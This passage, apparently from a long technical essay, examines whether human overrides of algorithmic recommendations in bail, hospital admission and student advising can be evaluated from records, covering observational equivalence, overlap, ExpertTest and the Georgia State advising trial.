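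This setting makes the assumption unusually plausible, but judges could also search a defendant's criminal history online, as thoroughly as they liked. The variables that Imai and colleagues list include past charges and convictions, but not what each judge's search found. They also have to assume that the numbers preserve everything in the police statement that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

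If the assumption is correct, two judges who have equivalent files and decide differently must do so for reasons unrelated to the defendant's prospects, such as how strict each judge is. A judge might still improve on the tool by reading the police statement, which isn't one of the tool's inputs, but another algorithm could use the statement too. Imai and colleagues learn a bail rule from the recorded information. When they assume higher costs for cash bail and needless detention, the estimated value of the judges' decisions falls much more sharply than the rule's, partly because they choose the best rule for each set of costs while the judges' decisions stay the same.

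The record may also already reflect someone's discretion. One officer told Riley about changing a defendant's employment or drug history when the defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the change. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether being employed meant working 20 or 30 hours a week. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations, which gives them a reason to avoid formal overrides.

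If an officer changes an entry and the tool then recommends what the officer wanted, the case appears in the data as one where the officer followed the recommendation. The causal graph would need an arrow from U to X, because the officer's private view of the defendant has affected the record. Two defendants with the same record may have had quite different records before the officer edited one of them.

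### Overrides as training signals

If overrides contain information that an algorithm lacks, developers could try training the algorithm on them. Singh and colleagues propose this for clinical AI. Their model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. An override provides a similar choice, since the clinician preferred some action a′ to the recommended action r. They model the probability of this preference as:

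P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × [V(a′) − V(r)])

V is the value of each action for a patient in this condition, under the clinic's payment contract. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. β increases with the clinician's skill, κ, so the system learns more from skilled clinicians' overrides.

This weighting is meant to keep a system from dropping good recommendations that clinicians don't feel able to carry out. Suppose 70% of clinicians override a good recommendation for that reason. A system that weighted all overrides equally would learn that the recommendation was bad and stop making it.

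Singh and colleagues also want the system to respond differently to different reasons for an override. If a clinician knew something that wasn't in the chart, developers should add that kind of information to the record. If she had the same facts but disagreed with the recommendation, the system should update V. If she had no time during the appointment, the system should learn nothing from the override. But clinicians don't reliably label their reasons, so the system has to infer them from evidence such as a clinician's past overrides and what skilled colleagues do with the same recommendation.

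The system also has to estimate skill, and its method is circular. It rates clinicians as skilled if their decisions fit the values it has learned, but it learned those values mainly from clinicians it had rated as skilled. A doctor who often notices things her colleagues miss could therefore get a low rating. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and try to break it by checking the learned values against patients' outcomes.

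That check is also subject to confounding. Singh and colleagues concede that "Causal attribution is necessary, not automatic", since a patient admitted to hospital after a referral might have been admitted anyway. They name unmeasured severity as one source of confounding. They propose established causal inference methods, such as matching or weighting patients so that the overridden and accepted cases have similar characteristics. But matching and weighting balance only recorded characteristics. When a clinician overrides because of something missing from the chart, these methods generally can't remove the resulting confounding.

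The same problem affects how the system infers the reasons for overrides. Singh and colleagues expect that if an override came from a lack of skill, the outcomes will confirm that it made things worse. In the frailty example, the admitted patients did have worse outcomes, even though the doctors' overrides helped by 20 points on average. A system that relied on those outcomes could conclude that the doctors lacked skill and give their overrides less weight.

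Singh and colleagues say that tests of their framework are under way. They also warn that some mistakes would be hard to detect from inside the system. If the system stops making a good recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so there are no new responses that could reveal the mistake.

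## Why the same data can fit opposite answers

Collecting more data may not show whether overrides improve outcomes, because different explanations of how the decisions and outcomes came about can produce exactly the same records. Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of recorded data. If two such models imply different effects of the overrides, a hospital can't tell from its records alone which model is right, whether it has records for 1,000 patients or a million.

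Schechtman and colleagues use a pair of models like this to prove that nobody can detect expertly targeted action from the distribution of the record, the action and the outcome alone. An action is expertly targeted if it helps, the person chose it because of unobserved context, and it helps more because of that context.

### Two models of the same advisers

In both models, D = 1 means that an adviser acts, for example by recommending a particular course, and Y = 1 means that the student does well. The models leave out X, as if all the students had the same record. Every variable is 0 or 1, so max(a, b) is 1 if either a or b is 1, and min(a, b) is 1 only if both are. p can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

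| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | U = 1 with probability p | None |
| Decision | D = max(U, ε₁), where ε₁ = 1 with probability p | D = 1 with probability 2p − p² |
| Outcome | Y = min(D, max(U, ε₂)), where ε₂ = 1 with probability p | Y = min(D, ε₂), where ε₂ = 1 with probability (p² − p − 1)/(p − 2) |

In Model 1, the adviser always acts when the context is present and sometimes acts when it isn't. Students do well only if the adviser acts and they have either the context or good luck. In Model 2, the adviser acts at random, and the students she acts on do well if they are lucky.

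If p is 0.5, Model 1 amounts to three fair coin tosses, one each for U, ε₁ and ε₂. The tosses have eight equally likely results, so eight students can represent them, one for each result. Four of the students have the context. The adviser acts on all four, and they all do well. She also acts, by chance, on two of the four without it, and one of those two does well. The two she leaves alone both do badly.

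In Model 2, the adviser acts with probability 0.75, and a student she acts on does well with probability 5/6. Multiplying these gives 0.625, or five students in eight, as in Model 1. The other entries match too:

| | Probability in both models | With p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser acts, student does well | p + p² − p³ | 0.625 |
| Adviser acts, student does badly | p − 2p² + p³ | 0.125 |
| Adviser doesn't act, student does well | 0 | 0 |
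| Adviser doesn't act, student does badly | (1 − p)² | 0.25 |

Schechtman and colleagues chose the probabilities in Model 2 to match Model 1. The adviser in Model 1 acts on a share 2p − p² of students, so the adviser in Model 2 does too. The fraction (p² − p − 1)/(p − 2) is the share of those students who do well in Model 1.

The causes differ, however. In Model 1, acting raises a student's chance of doing well from 0 to 100% if the context is present and from 0 to 50% if it isn't. The adviser always acts when the context is present and acts half the time when it isn't. Her actions on students with the context therefore meet all three conditions for expertly targeted action. Model 2 has no context for the adviser to target, and acting raises every student's chance from 0 to 5/6.

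One step in the published proof needs a small repair, which doesn't change the conclusion. The step calculates the share of students who do well among those who have the context and on whom the adviser doesn't act. Model 1 has no such students, because the adviser acts on everybody with the context, so this share is undefined. The equation for Y can be used instead, since setting D to 0 makes Y equal 0 whatever the other variables are.

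Schechtman and colleagues also check that neither model has a redundant arrow, meaning one that could be removed from the graph without conflicting with the distribution. Without this check, one could easily make two models look different by adding an arrow that does nothing.

### What the two models prove

Any method that uses only the records must reach the same conclusion about both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. This rules out a general test for expertly targeted action, though some data sets are still unambiguous. If advisers never act, for example, none of their actions can be expertly targeted.

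The actions helped in both models. Suppose the algorithm recommended no action for any of these students, so that every action was an override. The override effect is then 5/6 in both models, because five out of six students do well after the adviser acts and none would have done well otherwise. The models differ only in whether she was responding to something outside the record.

Even in Model 1, where many of the adviser's actions are expertly targeted, her choices aren't especially good. With p = 0.5, 62.5% of students do well under her choices. Acting on every student, regardless of context, would do better in both models, with 75% doing well in Model 1 and about 83% in Model 2.

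Suppose the adviser has time to act on only three quarters of students, the share she acts on in the models. If she chose them at random in Model 1, about 56% of all students would do well, so her targeting adds about 6 percentage points. In Model 2, it makes no difference which students she chooses. A university deciding whether to choose students at random instead of letting its advisers choose would want to know which model was right, but it couldn't learn this from the records.

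### Same records, opposite effects

A hospital's more basic question is usually whether the overrides helped or harmed. To show that records can leave this open too, we need two models that fit the same records but give the override effect opposite signs. The pair below illustrates this with the invented hospital and is not a result from Schechtman and colleagues.

Suppose 260 of the 1,000 patients have a tremor that isn't in the record. Doctors admit 180 of these patients and 20 of the other 740. This is true in both a "helpful world", where the overrides help on average, and a "harmful world", where they do harm. The worlds have the same equations for the tremor and the decision:

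- U = 1 with probability 0.26
- D = 1 if ε₁ < d(U), where d(1) = 9/13 (about 69%) and d(0) = 1/37 (about 3%)
- Y = 1 if ε₂ < q(D, U)

The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so d and q are simply the chances of admission and of doing well. Only q differs between the two worlds:

| Chance of doing well, q(D, U) | Helpful world | Harmful world |
|---|---|---|
| Tremor, discharged | 45% | 90% |
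| Tremor, admitted | 75% | 75% |
| No tremor, discharged | 95% | 90% |
| No tremor, admitted | 75% | 75% |

In the helpful world, admission is good for patients with a tremor and bad for everybody else. In the harmful world, admission lowers everybody's chances by 15 points, and the tremor that the doctors are responding to has nothing to do with recovery.

These are the expected results for 1,000 patients:

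| | Patients | Do well in the helpful world | Do well in the harmful world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, tremor | 180 | 135 | 135 |
| Admitted, no tremor | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| **All admitted** | **200** | **150** | **150** |
| Discharged, tremor | 80 | 36 | 72 |
| Discharged, no tremor | 720 | 684 | 648 |
| **All discharged** | **800** | **720** | **720** |

The hospital has only the rows in bold, which are identical in both worlds. The distributions are also identical. In each world, a patient has a 72% chance of going home and doing well, an 8% chance of going home and doing badly, a 15% chance of being admitted and doing well, and a 5% chance of being admitted and doing badly.

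But m, the number of admitted patients who would have done well at home, is 100 in the helpful world (45% of 180 plus 95% of 20) and 180 in the harmful world (90% of 200). The override effect is therefore +25 points in the helpful world and −15 points in the harmful one.

The right policy also differs. In the helpful world, the doctors' decisions lead to 870 good outcomes, compared with 820 from discharging everybody and 750 from admitting everybody, so no rule based on the record could do as well. In the harmful world, discharging everybody would lead to 900 good outcomes, so the hospital should stop the overrides.

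The naive comparison of admitted and discharged patients gives −15 points in both worlds. This is correct in the harmful world, where the doctors' choices are unrelated to how patients would do at home, but 40 points too low in the helpful world.

The same records also fit a harmful world in which the tremor affects recovery. Suppose everybody still has a 90% chance of doing well at home, but the chance after admission is 80% with a tremor and 30% without one. Then 144 admitted patients with a tremor and 6 without one do well, which again makes 150. The records are unchanged, and admission still harms both groups.

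A doctor might also find it implausible that admission would harm anybody that much. She may be right, but her reason would come from medical knowledge rather than from the hospital's records. Without further assumptions, the records are consistent with any value of m from 0 to 200.

### Unlimited data

A larger sample would not help the hospital choose between the two worlds, because they agree on every figure it could estimate.

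*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a learner, such as a statistical program, that tries to work out a system's causal model by observing it. The learner already knows which variables directly affect which others, but some combinations of causes never occur in the data. Several models therefore fit the data perfectly and differ only in what they predict for those combinations.

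The learner has to choose one of these models. Its error is the share of possible interventions whose results the chosen model gets wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the learner's expected error is at least half of the largest disagreement between any two models that fit. For example, if two models disagree about 40% of interventions, any model the learner picks must differ on at least 20% from at least one of them, which might be the correct model. More data can reveal rare combinations, but not ones that never occur.

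They also ran an experiment with images of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Neural networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, 26% of the networks' answers disagreed with labels based on the digit's shape. Testing the networks on more unedited images would not have revealed this, because in those images shape and colour always led to the same answer.

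The hospital example is ambiguous because a variable is missing from the record. The theorem by Khanzadeh and colleagues instead concerns combinations that never occur, which can be a problem even when the record includes every variable.

### Leaving out the record

The advising models leave out X, although the question is what people add to an algorithm that uses X. Schechtman and colleagues say that this omission corresponds to a setting where the person doesn't follow the algorithm's recommendations. They also explain that X can be restored by letting it be 0 or 1 and multiplying the expressions for D and Y by X in both models. Nothing then changes for students with X = 1, while for students with X = 0 the adviser never acts and the outcome is always bad. The two models still produce the same data and still disagree about the students with X = 1.

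The hospital example doesn't need this step because all 1,000 patients have the same record. If the records differed, each group of patients with identical records could have a similar pair of worlds. Comparing groups might help if the analyst knew, for example, that admission had the same effect in all of them, but that would be a further assumption.

### Every causal claim needs assumptions

A more general objection is that these difficulties aren't specific to overrides. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the whole field as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Schechtman and colleagues use the same general fact in their proof: from data on two variables alone, one generally cannot tell whether one variable affects the other, whether they have a common cause, or both.

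Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, study this problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means observing a decision, doing means setting it, and imagining means asking what would have happened to the same case under a different decision. Answers about imagining also answer questions about doing, and answers about doing also answer questions about seeing, but the reverse is generally false.

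*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends this result by showing that the exceptions, in which data from experiments do settle questions about imagining, are negligible in a precise mathematical sense. Statistical data could never verify an assumption strong enough to let experiments settle such questions in general. This holds even when the order of the variables is known, so knowing that the doctor's decision came before the outcome wouldn't be enough.

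In one of their examples, applied to the hospital, doctors admit patients by tossing a coin. Half of the patients would do well only if admitted, and the other half only if discharged. In the data, half of the patients do well under each decision. The data would look the same if half of the patients did well whatever the decision and the other half did badly whatever the decision. An experiment would also give the same result in both cases, so the hospital could not tell whether the decision determined every patient's outcome or had no effect on any of them.

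The objection is correct that the problem is general. Researchers still learn about causes from observational data by making assumptions, some of them very powerful. Ibeling and Icard mention a class of models with linear equations and noise that does not follow a bell curve, in which the data always determine the full causal model. But that class excludes hidden common causes, so it does not help when the doctors may be responding to an unrecorded tremor.

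Overrides are a particularly hard case because analysts usually assume that, given the record, the decision is independent of the potential outcomes. That assumption rules out the private information that might make overrides worthwhile. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about public services, where caseworkers probably have information that administrative data leave out, and the observed data cannot show whether such confounding is present.

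Some assumptions are easier to defend than others. In the Utah bail study, Imai and colleagues had to assume that showing the judge a risk score affected a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. They argue that defendants could not have known whether the judge had the score, because there was no live hearing. Someone could check this by looking at how the court worked. It is much harder to check their other assumption, that the judge's decision did not depend on anything relevant that was not recorded.

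### Recording the context

The hospital could also try to record the context. If nurses noted every tremor, an analyst could tell the two worlds apart by looking at the 80 patients with a tremor whom doctors sent home, of whom 36 did well in the helpful world and 72 in the harmful one. The analyst could then apply the discharged patients' rates to the admitted patients, separately for those with and without a tremor. This gives the correct m in each world, which is 81 + 19 = 100 in the helpful one and 162 + 18 = 180 in the harmful one.

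This is a good reason to improve records, but better records solve the problem only under two conditions. First, as with the nurses' notes on frailty, the record must include all other relevant context. Otherwise someone could build a new pair of worlds that match on the tremor but differ in, for example, the effect of living alone.

Second, doctors must sometimes make different decisions about patients with the same enriched record, a condition statisticians call overlap. In the example, doctors discharge 80 of the 260 patients with a tremor, and these 80 show how the admitted ones would have done at home. If the doctors had admitted all 260, there would have been no discharged patients with a tremor to compare them with, which is an instance of the problem that Khanzadeh and colleagues describe.

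D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, point out that researchers often add variables to make hidden confounding less likely, but this makes overlap harder to achieve. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this happens because decisions become more predictable as the analyst knows more about each case. If the record contained everything the doctors used and they always followed the same reasoning, patients with the same record would always receive the same decision, so there would be no overlap.

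Many statistical methods require an even stronger condition, called strict overlap, in which each decision has at least some fixed, nonzero probability for every record. D'Amour and colleagues show that this becomes very demanding when there are many variables, because admitted and non-admitted patients must then be nearly the same on average across those variables. That would be surprising if doctors used many of those variables to decide whom to admit.

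Large samples solve part of this problem. Ten yes-or-no observations about each patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so a hospital with 1,000 patients would have only one patient or none for many combinations. A million patients would fill most of these gaps, but if doctors always make the same decision for patients with a given combination, a larger sample would still have no data on the alternative.

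The hospital needs the decisions to vary for a reason unrelated to the patients' prospects. In the example, the doctors discharged 80 of the patients with a tremor. Those patients are a fair comparison for the admitted ones if they were discharged because the doctors were tired or beds were short, but not if their tremor was milder. In that case, the record would also need to include the tremor's severity.

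### Choices without outcomes

Some data sets contain even less information than the hospital's records. A log of dismissed medication alerts, for example, may include the clinicians' choices but not what happened to the patients. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that it can be impossible to tell from choices alone whether a person is biased.

In the model, a user repeatedly chooses between several options whose success rates she doesn't know. She learns from what she perceives, while an AI system observes her choices but not the results. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means that each time she draws a success rate for each option at random from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw.

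A biased user sometimes misperceives the results. She perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option truly succeeds with probability μ, it seems to her to succeed with probability:

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

An unbiased user whose options actually succeed with probability ν would start with the same beliefs as her, perceive successes at the same rates, and update and choose in the same way. The two users' sequences of choices therefore have exactly the same distribution, however long the AI system observes them. If the system initially assigns a 50% probability to the user being biased, it will still assign 50% after a million choices.

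The two explanations can imply opposite answers about whether the user is choosing well. Suppose u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, so the user sees 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes. An option that works 60% of the time will seem to work 50% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time will seem to work 70% of the time, so she will come to favor the worse option. Her choices will look exactly like those of an unbiased user for whom that option really is better.

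Biechy and colleagues tested the result in simulations, including some where the bias reversed the order of the options. Standard classification methods identified biased users about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An observer that also had the actual outcomes could gradually tell the two kinds of user apart.

The result resembles the one by Schechtman and colleagues, but different data are missing. The AI system lacks data on how often each option really succeeds, so it can't distinguish a distorted view of the options from an accurate view of different options. The hospital has outcomes only for the decisions its doctors made, and it doesn't know why they made them.

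The theorem by Biechy and colleagues also covers only a fixed bias, in which the chance of misperceiving a result stays the same. Under confirmation bias, people discount results that conflict with their beliefs, so the chance of misperception changes as those beliefs do. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal that kind of bias. They do show that an observer can detect it by making an option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In their simulations this took 16 to 27 rounds, which they consider far too disruptive for real use. The same test can't reveal a fixed bias if the user always perceives failures correctly, because she then sees the forced failures as an unbiased user would.

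## Testing whether people use information the algorithm lacks

Records alone generally can't show whether overrides helped, but they can sometimes show whether a person's judgments contain information that the recorded data lack. This is easiest to test when the person only predicts an outcome and the prediction doesn't change it. The results are harder to interpret when the person acts on the case, as doctors and college advisers do.

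### How the test works

Alur and colleagues designed ExpertTest, a test for predictions. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor predicts that only one of them will have a serious bleed. Exactly one of them does. If the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the record, she is as likely to have picked the wrong patient as the right one. If she picks the right one in most pairs like this, she is probably using information that isn't in the record.

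The hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis, is that she adds nothing to the record. With Ŷ for her prediction, it is:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that for patients with the same record, her prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The test has six steps:

1. Pair up patients with identical records, or with the most similar records available. L is the number of pairs.
2. Calculate the doctor's loss on the real data, such as her number of wrong predictions.
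3. Toss a fair coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two predictions, so that each patient gets the one she made for the other.
4. Calculate the loss on the reshuffled data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000. K is the number of repetitions.
6. Find the share of reshuffled data sets with a smaller loss than the real data, settling ties at random. This share is (almost exactly) the p-value, which is low if the doctor's performance would be surprising under the null hypothesis.

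An analyst doesn't need to know how the doctor makes her predictions. If two patients' records are identical and the null hypothesis is true, both ways of assigning her two predictions to the two patients are equally likely.

With yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, a swap can change the number of errors only if both the predictions and the outcomes differ within the pair. Suppose there are 10 such pairs and the doctor is right in 9. Under the null hypothesis each pair is a fair coin toss, so the chance of getting 9 or more right is (10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. (ExpertTest would give about 0.6%, because it counts only half of the ties against her.)

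### Imperfect matches

Most records have no exact match, so the test often pairs patients who are only similar. This can make a doctor without any private information look as if she has some. For example, if she considers age, she may predict a bleed for a 70-year-old but not for the 60-year-old paired with him. If older patients bleed more often, she will tend to be right, but she got the patients' ages from the record.

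Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this leads to a false rejection of the null hypothesis:

P(false rejection) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the p-value below which the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, often 5%. If the null hypothesis is true, each pair's two predictions had some probability of falling the other way round, and ε is the largest gap between that probability and one half for any pair. It is zero if all the matches are exact. If ε is 1%, the middle term is up to 10 percentage points with 10 pairs and up to 63 with 100 pairs.

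In one of their simulations, the expert had no private information and the record contained three continuous features. When the test paired up all 500 cases, it wrongly rejected the null hypothesis every time.

Using only the closest pairs reduces this risk, but a test with few pairs can miss real expertise. In another simulation, where all matches were exact, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about 60% of 150 pairs. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right in about 75% of them to be detected as often.

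### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine features:

- four measurements: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure and pulse
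- four yes-or-no items: heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools (a sign of bleeding)
- the patient's sex, which affects how the score treats haemoglobin

Guidelines suggest that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. The study treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

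| | Patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks much more accurate than the doctors if the cut-off is 7, but using that cut-off would mean sending home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, compared with about 1% for the doctors. A cut-off of 0 admits slightly more patients than the doctors did and is about equally accurate. Much of the doctors' apparent inaccuracy therefore reflects their caution about sending patients home.

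The test compared pairs of patients matched on nine features. The closest 1,000 pairs all matched exactly, but when the test used as many pairs as possible, 265 of the 1,808 pairs didn't.

| Pairs | Informative pairs the doctors got right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 of 6 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 of 13 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 of 23 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 of 44 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 of 70 | below 0.001 |

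Only 44 of the first 1,000 pairs were informative, meaning that doctors admitted one patient and not the other, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. The result doesn't depend on how bad it is to miss a sick patient compared with admitting a healthy one, because swapping the two decisions in an informative pair either adds one error of each kind or removes one of each.

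The doctors could add information and still make fewer correct decisions than some of the score's cut-offs, because accuracy depends on all their decisions, including many needless admissions, while the test measures only whether they can tell apart patients with the same features. A doctor might learn, for example, that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

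The doctors might also have used the exact test results. The score converts its four measurements to coarse scales, so two patients could match even if their haemoglobin levels differed. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the exact values. No two patients had identical values, but the closest 1,000 pairs were very similar. The doctors were right in 36 of 42 informative pairs.

A more serious problem is that admission can affect the outcome as well as predict it. Patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital only after being admitted, and some of those who had one might have recovered at home. If so, admission would make an "adverse outcome" more likely even if the doctors knew nothing beyond the record. Alur and colleagues argue that missing outcomes are much less of a problem at these hospitals, because a specialist usually decided on the procedure and the data record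 whether patients who were sent home came back. However, they acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes.

### Patients an algorithm can't tell apart

ExpertTest can detect extra information, but it doesn't show in which cases to use it. It also works poorly with complex data such as X-rays, where no two patients match. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) addresses both problems by grouping patients whom no available algorithm can usefully tell apart.

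They start with a set of algorithms, F, such as all neural networks of a certain design. A group of patients S is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in F:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities move together, and α is now a small tolerance, not a p-value. The patients in such a group may have different X-rays, but no algorithm in F can predict well which of them have the disease. If a doctor's predictions are related to the outcome within the group, she is adding information that those algorithms don't provide.

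The method divides all patients into groups like this and learns how to use the doctor's predictions in each one. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that in every group its average squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in F by at least:

4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

For example, suppose half of the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and no algorithm in F can help tell which ones (so α is 0). An algorithm can then do no better than give every patient a 50% chance, for a squared error of 0.25. If a doctor correctly classifies 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung and 75% of those without, the covariance between her predictions and the outcomes is 0.125. Using her predictions reduces the error by 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625, to 0.1875. If her predictions were unrelated to the outcome, the method would give them no weight.

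In a chest X-ray task, doctors were less accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance.

These doctors may not have had private information, though. If F contains only simple algorithms, a doctor may just be reading the X-ray in a way those algorithms can't. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) also emphasises that the choice of F affects what a result shows about human expertise. A hospital that found such a group might be able to replace the doctor with a better algorithm, or it might need information that only she can collect.

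The X-ray study avoids one difficulty because a diagnosis doesn't affect whether a lung has already collapsed. Most overrides, however, are meant to change what happens next.

### When the person acts

Schechtman and colleagues adapted ExpertTest to actions. Their version, ExpertTest\*, swaps the actions that two matched people received, and its null hypothesis is that the action is unrelated to the outcome once the record is known:

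Y ⊥ D | X

The algorithm makes the same recommendation for two patients with the same record, so if their doctors made different decisions, one doctor overrode it. The test therefore compares cases where doctors overrode the recommendation with cases where they followed it.

The trouble is that an action can be related to the outcome either because it affected the outcome or because private information influenced both. In the invented hospital, 75% of the 200 admitted patients did well, compared with 90% of the 800 discharged ones. ExpertTest\* would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, but at least three explanations fit:

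| Admitted patients who would have done well at home (m) | What happened | Source of the association |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Admission lowers everybody's chances by 15 points, and the doctors' choices are unrelated to patients' prospects | The action's effect |
| 150 | Admission affects nobody, but the doctors admit patients with worse prospects | Private information |
| 100 | The doctors admit patients with worse prospects, and admission helps them on average | Both |

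Schechtman and colleagues prove what can still be concluded. If the action and the outcome are related given the record, at least one of two statements must be true (their Proposition 3.3):

- For some people, the action changes the chance of a good outcome.
- For some people, context outside the record changes the chance that they receive the action.

Neither implies that the action helped. Even if both are true, they may be true of different people.

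The test can also screen for expertly targeted actions, which help, respond to unobserved context, and help more because of that response. Under an assumption called faithfulness, such actions are always associated with the outcome (Proposition 3.2), so finding no association rules out expert targeting. If there is an association, the action might be expertly targeted, but, as with the general impossibility result, we can't tell from the records whether it is.

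Schechtman and colleagues use ExpertTest\* to test whether receiving an action predicts a good outcome, and also whether *not* receiving it does. They test both directions because people who receive a helpful action can still do worse than average, like the frail patients in the earlier example.

### Effects that cancel out

Faithfulness is the assumption that two variables are unrelated in the data only when the structure of the causal graph implies it. It rules out cases where two paths connect the variables but cancel exactly. For example, an adviser's help could appear unrelated to students' results if it improves them but she tends to help students who are likely to struggle.

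Suppose 1,000 students have identical records, but 200 of them have trouble at home that the records don't show. Without help, 50% of those 200 would enrol next term, compared with 80% of the others. An adviser finds out which students have trouble at home and helps only them.

| Effect of the adviser's help | Helped students who enrol | Other students who enrol | Association in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
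| None | 100 of 200 (50%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | Negative |
| +15 points | 130 of 200 (65%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | Negative |
| +30 points | 160 of 200 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | None |
| +40 points | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | Positive |

If the help adds 30 points, it brings the students in trouble exactly up to the level of the others. The adviser has targeted her help expertly as long as the other students would have benefited less, but the test would detect no association between her actions and the students' outcomes.

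Schechtman and colleagues consider such cancellation "quite rare". In models with only linear effects, for example, it has zero probability if the sizes of the effects are drawn at random, a result for which they cite Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), among others.

But advisers don't choose how much to help at random. Many advising programmes aim to close the gap between struggling students and everyone else, much as a thermostat aims to keep a house at a set temperature. On cold days the furnace burns more fuel and the house stays at 20 degrees, so records would show almost no association between fuel use and indoor temperature, even though the furnace keeps the house warm. An adviser has much less control over a student than a thermostat has over a room, but the association between help and outcomes is most likely to disappear when a programme succeeds in closing the gap.

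The two groups' enrolment rates don't have to match exactly to defeat the test. Suppose 78% of the helped students enrol, compared with 80% of the others. If an analyst paired each helped student with one of the others, about 66 of the 200 pairs would be informative, because only one of the two students would enrol. That would be the helped student in about 31 pairs and the other student in about 35, a split that looks like coin tossing.

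A lack of association is therefore weak evidence that advisers don't use private information well. The objection doesn't apply when the test finds an association, because Proposition 3.3 doesn't require faithfulness.

### The Georgia State trial

Schechtman and colleagues applied their test to an advising programme called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success. Specially trained advisers used an early-warning system, regularly reviewed students' degree plans and offered help when a problem arose. Eleven American institutions took part in a randomised trial of the programme. At Georgia State University, the trial included 1,037 students who entered in 2016, of whom 520 were in the programme and 517 received the usual advice.

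After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned 6 more credits, on average. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Schechtman and colleagues take these figures from earlier evaluations of the trial, which found no significant benefits at the other ten institutions. One possible reason is that each adviser in the Georgia State programme had about 150 students, half the university's usual number, while many of the other institutions struggled to keep enough advisers.

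The trial is good evidence that the programme worked at Georgia State, but it doesn't show why, because it assigned students to the whole programme rather than to particular kinds of help. The benefits could have come from the early warnings, the advisers' judgment, the extra time for each student or some combination.

Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs of the advisers' judgment in the records of students in the programme. After removing students with missing data, they had 424 students and 3,507 meetings over four years. At each meeting, advisers could mark any of 20 interventions, such as advising a student to see an instructor or change a schedule. They marked 8,385 interventions in total.

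The researchers matched students on information from when they started college, such as school grades, admission test scores and family finances. They left out race and ethnicity because the university doesn't use them in its early-warning systems. They then tested whether each intervention was related to having a grade average of at least 3.5 that term or to enrolling the next term. With 20 interventions and two directions, there were 40 tests for each outcome, so they adjusted the p-values to limit false discoveries. Five interventions were significant:

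| Intervention | Outcome | Informative pairs in which the student who received it did better | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review degree plan | High grades | 70 of 111 | 0.040 |
| Schedule an appointment | High grades | 45 of 121 | 0.040 |
| Correct schedule | High grades | 32 of 87 | 0.050 |
| Discuss problems with progress | High grades | 35 of 98 | 0.050 |
| Recommend schedule | Enrolled next term | 24 of 32 | 0.040 |

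Three of the five predicted *worse* grades. The advisers may have been helping students who were already in trouble, or their advice may have done harm, and the test can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

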